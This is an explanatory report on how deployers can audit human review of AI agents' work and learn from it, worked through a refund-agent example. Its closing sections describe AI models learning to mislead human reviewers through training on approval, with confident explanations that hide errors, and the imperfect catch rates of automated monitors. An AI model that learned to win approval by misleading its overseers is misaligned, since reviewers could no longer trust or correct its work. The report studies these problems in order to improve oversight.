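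This method fails if everyone uses the same workaround. For example, if every office approves low-value refunds in bulk, no office will stand out. Koppel and colleagues warn that some workarounds may have become accepted as best practice, in which case their study would have missed them.

### Observing and interviewing staff without blame

The retailer can use its records to decide where to look, but it usually has to watch people work and talk to them to find out why they avoid the agent or its checks. An interviewer could ask an employee to go through a recent claim step by step and point out what slows them down. Employees are likely to answer questions about their work more honestly than questions about whether they follow the rules.

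Managers' impressions are not a good way to find workarounds. In a study by the security company Okta, 96% of UK executives believed they could see which AI tools people used, while 55% of knowledge workers used unapproved ones, according to City AM's *Controlling the sprawl of shadow AI*. Some executives may know about these tools and tolerate them, but many are probably overconfident about how much they can see.

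Employees will be less candid if they expect punishment. In WalkMe's survey, 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using unapproved tools, although only 21% of workers had ever been warned about AI policies and 34% didn't know which tools were approved. According to the NCSC, people usually use unapproved technology because they are struggling to complete a task with the approved tools, and rarely with malicious intent. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* advises employers to make it safe for staff to be open about such use. The retailer could promise not to discipline anyone for a workaround they disclose, unless it involves something like theft.

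People may still behave differently when someone is watching. The nurses in Koppel's study knew researchers were observing how they gave drugs, so they probably followed the rules more closely than usual. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* used disguised observation, in which observers hide their real purpose, in four Dutch hospitals. This may be more accurate, but an employer that tried it could lose the trust it needs for honest interviews.

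The retailer could ask recent recruits how colleagues taught them to handle a claim, and compare their answers with the written procedure. This could reveal workarounds that existing staff now consider part of the job, because recruits are more likely to remember being taught them.

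## How should reviewers' guidelines change?

A deployer with a low catch rate should find out why reviewers' decisions went wrong before it rewrites its guidelines. Telling reviewers to be more careful helps only if carelessness is the problem. The retailer's refund employees, for example, may be working from a vague policy or a screen that hides the evidence.

### Finding the cause

The retailer can start with random samples of both overrides and accepted proposals, as in the audits described earlier. Two adjudicators then decide each claim independently. They see the claim and the evidence, but not the agent's proposal, the employee's decision or the employee's identity. After they record their answers, the retailer shows them the proposal, the decision and what was on the employee's screen, which they need to assign a cause. The employee's identity can stay hidden.

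*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a similar method in a hospital. A doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse agreed on criteria, judged sampled alerts independently and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. A mixed panel would suit the retailer too, since a fraud investigator and a refund clerk are likely to notice different things.

Each cause calls for a different remedy:

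| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | The agent overlooked an earlier refund for the same coat | Correct the agent's prompt or tools |
| Reviewer error | The employee opened the photograph but missed that it showed a different kettle | Give feedback and practice on that kind of claim |
| Unclear policy | The policy doesn't define a "suspicious" claim | Rewrite the rule |
| Missing information | The courier's records are in a system that neither the agent nor the employee can open | Provide access, and escalate these claims until then |
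| Poor interface | The photographs are in a separate window that takes half a minute to load | Show them beside the proposal |

Adjudicators should consider reviewer error last. They can ask whether another competent employee, with the same policy, screen and time, would probably have made the same mistake. If so, retraining one person won't prevent it. Many errors have two causes. For example, the agent may overlook an earlier refund, and the employee may miss it because the screen shows only refunds under the current order number. Adjudicators should record both causes, because correcting either would have prevented the second refund.

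Sometimes a person is right to override a system that worked as designed. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined 307 overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. They judged separately whether each alert had followed its rules and whether the doctor was right to override it. They found that 246 alerts had followed their rules and 244 overrides were right, so both must have been true for at least 183 alerts. In many of those cases the rule was probably too broad.

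Rejections of coding agents' work also have many causes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work, and 33.1% had no visible explanation. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), which sorted 600 rejections into different categories, attributed 38% to reviewers abandoning the change and 22% to problems in the code. A deployer that counted every rejection as an agent error would greatly overstate the agent's error rate. The adjudicators therefore also need categories for "no error" and "unknown".

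Missing information deserves its own category because it can look like an agent error. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) includes cases where better instructions would not have helped, because the agent could not complete the change without access to private data or to files stored elsewhere.

### Why stated reasons mislead

Reviewers in a hurry give poor data about why they overrode the agent, whether they pick from a menu of reasons or write in a comment box, though asking them would be easier.

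The Saudi hospitals required doctors to choose a reason from a menu for each override. Across 4.2 million overrides, the most common choice was "Physician Approved Override" (43.3%), which only repeats that an override happened. The next most common was "No Overridden Reason Selected" (37.7%). Doctors could then type an explanation, but did so for fewer than one override in 200. Of those entries, 68% were meaningless, such as "CCCC".

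More specific menu options can also mislead. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% of overrides, more than any other reason. That option records an intention, so it can't show whether the prescriber then monitored the patient. A refund employee who selects "evidence checked" may likewise not have checked anything.

Comments are still useful for discovering reasons that the menu leaves out. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* studied an alert about high blood pressure. The most common menu choice was that the doctor would measure the pressure again, but in 98 free-text comments, doctors also wrote that another doctor was responsible, that the patient couldn't tolerate the drug, or that the alert disrupted their work. People who write comments may not be typical, so a deployer should use comments to find reasons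 to investigate, not to estimate how common each reason is. A language model can summarise the comments, as in *Why do users override alerts?*, but it can't recover the reasons of people who wrote nothing.

### When adjudicators disagree

The adjudicators' own judgements may be unreliable, so the retailer should measure how often they agree before they discuss any claims. Simple agreement can be misleading because two people who guessed would sometimes give the same answer. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

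κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two adjudicators judge the same 100 proposals, and each marks 50 as wrong. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 50 by chance, about 25 that both mark wrong and 25 that both mark right. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, or 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

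In a pilot for the Saudi study, the two assessors had a kappa of 0.62 on whether alerts were displayed correctly and 0.71 on whether the overrides were appropriate. Alsaidan and colleagues describe both as substantial agreement.

Kappa is harder to interpret when errors are rare. If each adjudicator marks only ten of the 100 proposals as wrong, we would expect them to agree on 82 by chance. Agreeing on 90 then gives a kappa of only 0.44, even though they agreed more often than in the first example. The retailer should report the simple agreement rate alongside kappa, and compare kappas only between samples with similar shares of errors.

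A low kappa is a reason to examine the policy before blaming reviewers. If two experienced adjudicators with the whole file and plenty of time can't agree, the retailer can't expect an employee with a minute per claim to find the right answer. Suppose kappa is 0.8 for late deliveries but 0.3 for suspected fraud. The retailer should read the fraud claims on which the adjudicators differed. It might find that one adjudicator becomes suspicious at two recent refunds and the other at five. Once the retailer has set a number, the adjudicators can apply it to fresh claims to see whether agreement improves. If it doesn't, they may need training, or the claims may have no single right answer.

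A high kappa doesn't prove that the adjudicators are right, because both may misread the policy in the same way. It also doesn't mean that they found the cause. The coders who examined the 353 rejected pull requests had a kappa of about 0.90, but the cause remained unknown for a third of them.

### A guideline before and after

Suppose the retailer's audit shows that employees miss photographs of the wrong product, overlook returns under other order numbers and disagree about what is suspicious. It could change its guideline like this:

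| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence to open** | "Check the evidence carefully." | "For damaged goods, open the order record and every photograph, and check that the photograph shows the model ordered. For returns, search by customer as well as order number." |
| **When to escalate** | "Escalate anything suspicious." | "Send the claim to the fraud team if it is over £200, if the customer has had three refunds in 90 days, or if two pieces of evidence conflict. If a record won't open, send the claim to your team leader. Do not accept it." |
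| **What may pass unreviewed** | "Use your judgement on small claims." | "Lost parcels up to £20, if the courier confirms the loss and the system finds no earlier refund." |

The new version tells employees what to look for, so an auditor can check whether they followed it. The retailer would have to use its own audits to choose the thresholds. Suppose it receives 3,000 claims a month for lost parcels worth up to £20, and an audit of 600 finds one error. That suggests about five errors a month. They would cost £60 at £12 each, while reviewing every claim for 30 seconds would take 25 hours. Because the audit is small, the true figure could be as high as 28 errors a month, or about £335, but employees reviewing every claim wouldn't have caught all of those either. The retailer should continue to audit a random share of these claims in case the error rate rises.

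A general instruction to be more critical could make decisions worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, where the AI was right 75% of the time, an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The retailer should therefore check that a new guideline raises the catch rate without making employees reject many more correct proposals. It could give the guideline to a random half of employees first and audit both groups.

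Employees also have to be able to follow the guideline. An employee with 400 claims to clear in a seven-hour shift has 63 seconds for each, and a photograph that takes half a minute to load uses up nearly half of that. Passi and Singh (2026) recommend in *The Oversight Fallacy* that deployers assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. Their fieldwork was in a computational biology laboratory, but their recommendation applies equally to refunds. If managers still expect 400 claims a day, employees will probably stop opening the photographs.

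### How hospitals used override data

Hospitals have removed and redesigned alerts after studying how often staff override them. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a programme that Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran in 2020. The hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared about 488,000 times a week. Staff accepted only 1.5% of them overall, and 9.1% of those that interrupted their work.

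Twenty-four volunteers, many of them clinicians, each chose one or more alerts to review. They looked at how each alert worked and how often people accepted it, then examined a random sample of the times it had appeared. They also read users' comments, contacted the people who saw the alert most often and checked the clinical evidence. Before trying to improve an alert, they had to consider whether it should exist. The programme's sponsors or clinical committees decided on the proposed changes, according to VUMC (2022).

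The volunteers reviewed 84 alerts. The hospital turned off ten, changed 42 and left 32 unchanged. For example, it replaced a pop-up about children's high blood pressure with a marker beside the reading. The number of alerts shown each week fell by about 71,000, or 15%, after adjusting for other changes over the period. But one unnecessary alert about chronic care accounted for more than half of the reduction.

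McCoy and colleagues did not report patient outcomes, so their results show that the programme reduced alerts but not that it made care safer. About 91% of the original alerts did not interrupt anyone, so the 15% reduction doesn't show how much interruptions fell. The volunteers competed for prizes, including one for removing the most clicks. That could encourage people to remove useful alerts, although the points system also rewarded careful analysis and follow-up.

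*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* found that overrides were also concentrated in a few alerts at the Mayo Clinic, where 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts produced nearly half of all overrides. One of the 11 warned staff that a patient was not in the right kind of isolation for an infection. Overrides of that alert rose sharply in April 2023, mostly at one site, but technical staff found no fault in the software.

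Interviews revealed two reasons. The clinic had just stopped requiring everyone to wear masks, and the alert, which was designed for infection control staff, also went to bedside nurses, who thought it was outside their job. Telling the nurses to accept more alerts would not have addressed either problem. The team recommended showing the alert only to infection control staff, without interrupting them. The study did not measure long-term effects on alert fatigue or patients.

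The strongest evidence that changing alerts improves decisions comes from a trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024), introduced software that warned doctors only about high-risk drug combinations. The nine units received it in random order, so the researchers could compare units that had it with units still waiting. Across 9,887 patients, the new alerts reduced high-risk combinations by 12% (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that patients also had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff more often monitored the remaining high-risk combinations properly.

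This supports giving reviewers fewer, more serious decisions, but only five of the nine units already had interaction alerts. In the other four, the trial apparently added alerts instead of removing minor ones. The 12% therefore combines the benefits of adding good alerts and removing minor ones.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 hospital studies of alerts, 58 of which did not report any patient outcomes. Eight of the 13 randomised trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 studies that looked at periods before and after a change or tracked a trend over time. That gap suggests that before-and-after comparisons may overstate the benefit, so a deployer that checks a new reviewers' guideline this way could overestimate how well it works.

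### Remedies for inattentive review

If the adjudicators find that reviewers had clear rules and good evidence but didn't use them, the retailer can try to get reviewers to pay closer attention. Experiments support some ways of doing this, though they usually didn't study people supervising agents.

Reviewers can record their own answer before they see the agent's. According to a summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), withholding the AI's advice or asking people to decide first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in tasks with a single decision. But three attempts to make people think harder failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Recording an answer first takes a lot of a reviewer's time, so the retailer might reserve this step for expensive or doubtful claims.

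A system can add deliberate friction by asking the reviewer a question before they approve anything. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both and a fourth was asked no questions.

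The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only in comparison with the "what if" group, not with the group that had no questions. An analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found that the assumptions group had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the group with no questions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that either question is better than none. People rated both questions together as the most helpful, although this combination didn't measurably reduce overreliance, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which prompts work.

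*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task alone. This is a good reason to make checking easier by putting the kettle photograph beside the catalogue picture before adding an "Are you sure?" pop-up.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such warnings made people less likely to adopt a biased AI system's mistakes in a simulated medical task. A warning about specific errors found in the retailer's audits would probably be more useful than a general one, because employees would know where to look.

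**Using more experienced reviewers** helps but is not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The suggestions were simulated and wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the drop may differ in size in normal work.

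The coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for giving reviewers feedback on the seeded errors they miss. Participants fixed more silent defects after seeing their scores, although practice may explain part of the gain.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many further remedies but test none. They suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, and regular practice without the agent. They would also stop rewarding reviewers for how much they approve, and bar people from approving work when they would benefit from the approval. Their two new proposals are to track whether reviewers ask for more evidence as the stakes rise, and to check whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. They warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance.

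Rotation and practice are easy enough to try. If the retailer already hides the agent's proposal on a random sample of claims to measure reliance, employees also use their own skills on those claims. The retailer should compare audit results for employees who rotate or practice with results for those who do neither, since practice may make people better at deciding claims but not at catching the agent's errors.

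### Replacing routine approvals with automated checks

An automated check can give reviewers more time for difficult decisions. In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic found a similar pattern when it compared flagged real sessions. A model identified serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic examined.

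This evidence is useful because it comes from people's own projects, but users chose their own method, so it can't show that the check caused the difference. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and the model may have misjudged some actions.

A more serious limitation is that the percentages cover only flagged sessions. Suppose users ran 100,000 sessions with each method, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automated ones. Then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be 63 harmful sessions, and 2.4% of the flagged automated ones would be 72, so the automated check would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged, so readers can't rule this out. On the other hand, if sessions with the automated check run longer, they give the agent more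 chances to do harm, which would make the check look worse than it is.

Sessions with manual approval may also include commands that nobody saw, because many users have rules that approve commands in advance. If so, Anthropic compared its check with manual approval as people use it, not with careful review. That is the right comparison for a deployer choosing between the two today, but it doesn't show that a person who reads each request would do worse than the check.

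Together with the planted-command experiment, the evidence justifies replacing routine prompts for coding agents with an automated check, but not removing people from decisions where a mistake would do serious harm. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic's check still missed 7% of deliberately difficult attacks after improvements, down from 12%. Control also returns to the user after the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people will still have to make some of the hardest decisions.

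The refund retailer could automate checks that need no judgement, such as whether the order exists, whether the refund exceeds the price and whether the customer has already received one. Employees would still judge whether a photograph shows genuine damage. Before making the change permanent, the retailer could spend a month randomly assigning low-value claims to the automated check or to an employee, then audit a sample from each group. Unlike in Anthropic's comparison, the two methods would handle similar claims, and the retailer would count the errors in all of them. It should also watch whether employees become less careful with the remaining claims, as some nurses did when they relied on barcode scanners and stopped reading drug labels.

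## How can corrections improve the agent's prompt?

A deployer can usually edit an agent's written instructions, or prompt, without the developer's help, and can use reviewers' corrections to decide what to edit. But the deployer has to test each new instruction before relying on it, because an instruction that fixes one kind of error can cause others.

### Working one instruction through

Suppose the retailer is running deployment B, where the agent makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 claims a month and employees catch 200 of them. Adjudicators have recorded a cause for each error they examined. The retailer takes the errors that adjudicators attributed to the agent and groups them by what went wrong, since employees may describe the same fault in different words. One group contains refunds for items that the retailer had already refunded under another order number. Employees had marked some of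 these "duplicate" and others "fraud".

The retailer then looks for the shared cause. The agent's logs show that it searches for earlier refunds only by order number, although its search tool can also search by customer. An instruction could fix that, so the retailer drafts one:

"Before you propose a refund, search for earlier refunds by customer as well as by order number. If the customer has already had a refund for the same item, propose to refuse."

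To test the draft, the retailer needs claims the agent got wrong and claims it got right. Now that it knows what to look for, it can search its payment records for more duplicates. Suppose it finds 60. It uses 20 to write the instruction and hides the other 40 from the writer, because an instruction may work on the examples that inspired it and fail on others. It also takes a random 600 proposals that adjudicators judged correct. It then runs both prompts on half of the hidden duplicates and half of the correct proposals:

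| | Old prompt | First draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates decided correctly, out of 20 | 4 | 17 |
| Previously correct proposals still correct, out of 300 | 298 | 291 |

The old prompt gets four duplicates right because an agent may succeed on a second attempt by chance. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) compared identical runs of one agent and found that about 32 of 168 tasks changed between success and failure, while the overall score barely moved. If the retailer had tested only the draft, it would have attributed some chance successes to the instruction.

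Once the retailer accounts for how common each kind of claim is, the draft would add more errors than it prevents. If 100 claims a month are duplicates, the draft prevents about 65 errors. But it also makes seven more errors than the old prompt on the 300 correct proposals. At that rate, it would add about 187 errors across the 8,000 proposals that the agent gets right each month. Most of the seven involved customers who had bought two of the same coat and returned both.

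The retailer therefore changes the last sentence to: "Propose to refuse only if the customer has already had refunds for as many of that item as they bought." The writer has now seen the results of the first test, so the retailer tests the new version on the remaining 20 duplicates and 300 correct proposals. If it gets 16 duplicates right, compared with four for the old prompt, and spoils no more correct proposals than the old prompt, it should prevent about 60 errors a month.

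### Releasing the change and keeping a way back

The test can still miss side effects. An instruction that made one in 150 correct proposals wrong would add about 53 errors a month, nearly cancelling the benefit, and there is a 13% chance that a sample of 300 would contain none of these errors. The retailer should therefore start by using the new prompt for a random 10% of claims.

In a month, about ten duplicates would go to the new prompt and 90 to the old one. If the agent gets eight of the ten right but only 18 of the 90, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Side effects on other claims are harder to detect, because with an audit of 300 accepted claims under each prompt, a difference of up to about six percentage points in the share of wrong claims could be due to chance. The retailer can learn more by auditing extra claims from customers with several orders, since the instruction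 is most likely to affect those. It should also put the same seeded errors in both groups, because employees may check a proposal less carefully if it cites an earlier refund and looks thorough.

The instruction may reduce the number of escaped errors by less than it reduces the number of errors the agent makes. Under the old prompt, the agent makes about 80 of these errors a month. Suppose employees already catch 60 of them. If the instruction prevents 60 of the 80, only about 15 fewer errors escape, because employees would have caught the other 45. Instructions based only on overrides will often have this weakness, because they address errors that somebody noticed. To find instructions that prevent escaped errors, the retailer has to examine the errors its audits find among accepted claims.

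The change also invalidates earlier baselines. In this example, the catch rate would fall from 10% to 8% because the agent now makes fewer of the errors that employees easily catch. Some of the retailer's seeded errors would also be out of date because they copy mistakes the agent now rarely makes.

Even the layout of a prompt can change an agent's baseline score. Jayaram and colleagues compared their memory system with a rival on the same model and tasks. Their system scored 89.3% and the rival 80.4%, but the two used different prompt templates. Without any memory, agents scored 79.8% with their template and 72.0% with the rival's, so the memory systems added similar amounts, 9.5 and 8.4 percentage points. The retailer should therefore record a new baseline for each version of the prompt.

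Before releasing the new prompt, the retailer should save the old one and decide what result, such as a rise in wrong refusals, would make it switch back. It also needs a list of the claims the agent handled under the new prompt, because it will still have to pay customers whom the agent wrongly refused, even after restoring the old prompt.

Reverting a change is harder if the agent stores its own lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule can return after someone deletes it. The agent acts on the rule, stores a record of what it did, and later derives the same rule from that record. They propose keeping the records but discarding each rule after one task. This design had the highest overall success rate of those they compared. Their evidence that errors return this way consists of associations between earlier and later rules.

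Correcting the agent in conversation may not be enough either. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested agents that had saved users' mistaken claims in their notes. With one agent, taking the claim back in conversation reduced failures on later tasks in the same domain from 36.3% to 33.6%, while editing the notes reduced them to 30.3%. GitHub (2026) limits how long mistaken memories last by deleting its Copilot agents' memories after 28 days, although an agent can renew a memory it has checked and found useful.

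### When to leave the prompt alone

An instruction can't supply missing data or fix a faulty tool. Telling the agent to check records it can't open may only encourage it to guess. If the customer search returned only the past month's refunds, the agent would miss older duplicates however well the retailer worded the new instruction.

Sometimes the agent lacks a single fact, which the deployer can store where the agent will look it up. In an example from *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026), a support agent said that anyone with access to the administration panel could reset another user's password. A user replied that only workspace owners could do so in the current version. The system stored this correction as a fact, but had to reword it because some questions brought up a general article about resetting your own password instead. To measure the effect of such facts, the researchers hid them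 from a random 20% of users for five days.

When a policy is disputed, managers need to decide it. Writing one adjudicator's idea of a suspicious claim into the prompt would make the agent consistent, but it would also set a policy that nobody had agreed to.

Corrections may also reflect one reviewer's taste. An employee who rewrites every apology to customers may be improving the agent's wording or may just prefer their own. The retailer can check whether other employees make the same change to similar messages. If they don't, it can apply the preference only to that employee's drafts. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) warns that a system that misjudges how widely feedback applies can spread one person's preference to other users' agents.

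Experts often reject output for reasons the agent could not have known. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) examined why developers did not adopt AI agents' comments on their code. The most common reason was that the developer had designed the code that way on purpose, and core project members gave 81 of the 112 such explanations. The second most common was that the suggestion was incorrect. Adding a note about the project's design to the prompt might prevent comments on intentional choices, but a general instruction to criticise less would also suppress useful comments.

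### Methods that learn from corrections automatically

Researchers have automated parts of this loop. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) describes an early method. When a user edits the agent's draft, a language model infers the preference behind the edit, and the system uses that preference to write later drafts. The method did better than the alternatives on two tasks, but the tests used GPT-4 in place of human users.

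Simulated users may be better at deciding when to object than at explaining why. *TellOnce* (2026), which studies how coding agents learn from one-time corrections, compared its simulated user with five real researchers. The simulated user spotted 95% of the occasions that called for a correction, but its feedback conveyed the researcher's preference in only 67% of them. An agent that learns well from simulated corrections may therefore learn preferences that real users don't have.

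More recent systems store lessons in a memory that the agent can search, without changing the underlying model. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their own memory system on 97 simulated banking requests, each attempted four times. After each attempt, the agent wrote a rule of the form "when this happens, do that".

| Model and feedback | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large, no memory | 6.4% |
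| Mistral Large, told only whether it had succeeded | 10.3% |
| Mistral Large, also shown the right actions after a failure | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no memory | 24.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown the right actions after a failure | 39.7% |

The retailer therefore has a reason to record what employees changed as well as whether they clicked "accept". But the test repeated the same 97 requests, so it measured how well agents handle recurring problems, not new ones. It also didn't account for reviewers' mistakes, because its feedback was always correct.

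Jayaram and colleagues had agents write lessons from their own past work and merge similar ones into guidelines. The best number of guidelines depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate rose from 79.8% to 89.3% when it was given all 191 of its guidelines. A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 39.9% to 51.2% with all 199 of its guidelines, but reached 55.4% with about 29 chosen for each task. GLM-5 scored 87.5% with or without guidelines. A deployer that changes models should therefore retest its instructions, because the new model may not need them or may do better with fewer.

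Jayaram and colleagues also found that a lesson could recur often and still be wrong. One agent had concluded from many tasks that it should keep requesting pages of results until a page contained fewer items than the limit. It assumed a limit of 20, but the system returned five at a time, so the agent stopped after the first page. The researchers fixed this by hand, with a guideline to continue until a page was empty. Similarly, if 50 refund employees make the same correction, the retailer knows the problem is common but still has to test the instruction it drafts in response.

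Memory does not always help much. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) tested agents that move databases from one system to another and scored how closely their output matched reference answers. An agent without memory scored 0.143, one with verified lessons 0.161 and one with unfiltered lessons 0.163. No version passed more than eight of 367 tests. Verifying the lessons made no measurable difference, but the scores depended more on the quality of the reference answers than on the agent, so a real difference may not have shown up in them.

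### Code-review tools that learn from developers

The clearest documented deployments are tools that comment on proposed code changes. Bugbot, from the software company Cursor, has learned from developers' reactions since April 2026. Zhao explains in *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules* that Bugbot uses downvotes, replies to its comments, and human reviewers' comments on problems it missed. It turns these into candidate rules, activates those that gather enough support, and disables rules that get consistently negative feedback. Users can also edit or delete the rules. Users have turned on the feature in more than 110,000 code repositories, and Bugbot has produced over 44,000 rules.

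Cursor reports that developers now resolve nearly 80% of the bugs Bugbot finds by the time they merge the code, up from 52% in July 2025. This increase is not evidence that the learned rules work, because Zhao attributes the improvement up to that point entirely to offline experiments. Zhao also treats unresolved findings as false positives, but a developer may leave a real bug for later or wrongly dismiss it.

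A resolved comment may not mean the bug was fixed either. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, tested a rule that counts a problem as resolved once someone changes the commented lines. The rule wrongly counted 72.9% of unfixed problems as resolved in artificial code histories. Bugbot's figure should be more reliable because an AI model judges whether the final code fixes the bug, and the model was nearly always right when Cursor checked examples with the developers who wrote the code.

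GitHub has better evidence that memory changes what developers do. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes agents that store facts about a project with the lines of code that support them, and check those lines before using a fact. In a randomised comparison, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on review comments rose from 75% to 77%. Memory probably caused these differences, but both figures only measure whether developers accepted the agents' work. GitHub also reports that memory improved the review agent's precision by 3% and recall by 4% in tests on past changes, which are small gains.

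*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) reports that developers rejected 56.3% of 31,073 comments by the review tool CodeRabbit, and that simple models could predict the rejections fairly well. A tool that learns from acceptance could use such predictions to withhold comments that developers are likely to reject. This would annoy developers less, but the tool would also withhold correct comments that they tend to dismiss.

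*From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka et al., 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to learned rules. It follows 464 rules that Kleene, a code review system at the Japanese company GA technologies, drew from human reviewers' comments. Over 65 days, Kleene cited 259 of these rules as the basis for a new comment. For 94 rules, at least one of those comments was followed by a recorded code change.

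These counts don't show which rules were good. In a close reading of 12 rules, Asada and colleagues found 56 clauses that Kleene had later used as reasons. Only two appeared explicitly in the original human comments, 38 added conditions to something a reviewer had written, and 16 had no source that the researchers could find. The additions may be useful. In ten constructed cases, a model given the rule found every problem, one given the original comments found eight, and one given neither found three. Ten cases are too few to tell whether the rule works better than the comments. A deployer should keep the original correction beside each instruction so that someone can check what the drafting added.

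Kleene's checks also tested whether the reviewer model produced a comment when a new rule applied, but not whether it wrongly produced one when the rule didn't apply. The retailer's first draft would have passed a test of only the first kind, because its fault appeared only on claims that the agent should have paid.

### When approval counts as correctness

If a deployer skips adjudication and gives the agent every accepted proposal as a correct example and every overridden one as an incorrect example, some of the examples will be mislabelled. In deployment B, 1,800 of the 9,700 proposals accepted each month (18.6%) are wrong, and 100 of the 300 overridden proposals (a third) are correct.

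Some learning methods still work well with that many wrong labels if the mistakes are random. *Hypothesis-Driven Skill Optimization for LLM Agents* (2026) flipped 20% of the success and failure labels that an agent learned from. The agent then succeeded at 47.6% of tasks, compared with 47.4% with clean labels and 40.5% without learned skills. Random mistakes do little harm because they affect good and bad instructions alike. With 20% of labels flipped, an instruction's measured success rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × its true rate, so a better instruction still tends to score higher.

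The wrong approvals in B are the errors that employees fail to notice, so they are not random. If 1,500 of the 1,800 are overpayments, the agent will learn to overpay from the approved examples. Adding more approved examples won't help, because employees will miss the same errors in those too. The retailer can still use approvals to choose which claims to adjudicate, but it should take examples only from claims that adjudicators have decided.

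### Why fewer overrides can mean more persuasive errors

Reviewers override an agent less often if it makes fewer mistakes, but also if its mistakes become harder to notice. Suppose the retailer tries two new prompts in deployment B. One halves the number of errors the agent makes. The other leaves the number of errors unchanged but makes the agent's explanations so confident that employees catch 5% of errors instead of 10%.

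| | Current prompt | Half as many errors | More confident explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's errors | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Overrides | 300 | 213 | 200 |
| Escaped errors | 1,800 | 900 | 1,900 |

If the retailer chose the prompt with the fewest overrides, it would pick the one with confident explanations and let through more than twice as many errors as with the better prompt.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same thing could happen when developers train models, and could reinforce itself. A tired reviewer approves quickly and accepts explanations because they are fluent. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Reviewers then find it even harder to stay critical, so their approvals become a worse guide for the next round of training. Developers can cause this without intending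 to, just by measuring approval when they want correct work that someone has properly checked.

Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, and researchers have tested only parts of it. The best-known test is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people rate highly, usually with a second model (the reward model) that predicts their ratings. After the models had this training, people judged their answers correct 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly any more accurate. In one question-answering test, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

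In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report serious faults in that experiment. The model had to answer questions about long stories, but it saw extracts too short to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions. The reward model saw none of the story. When they corrected these faults and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the tests with people. They also accept that optimising for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

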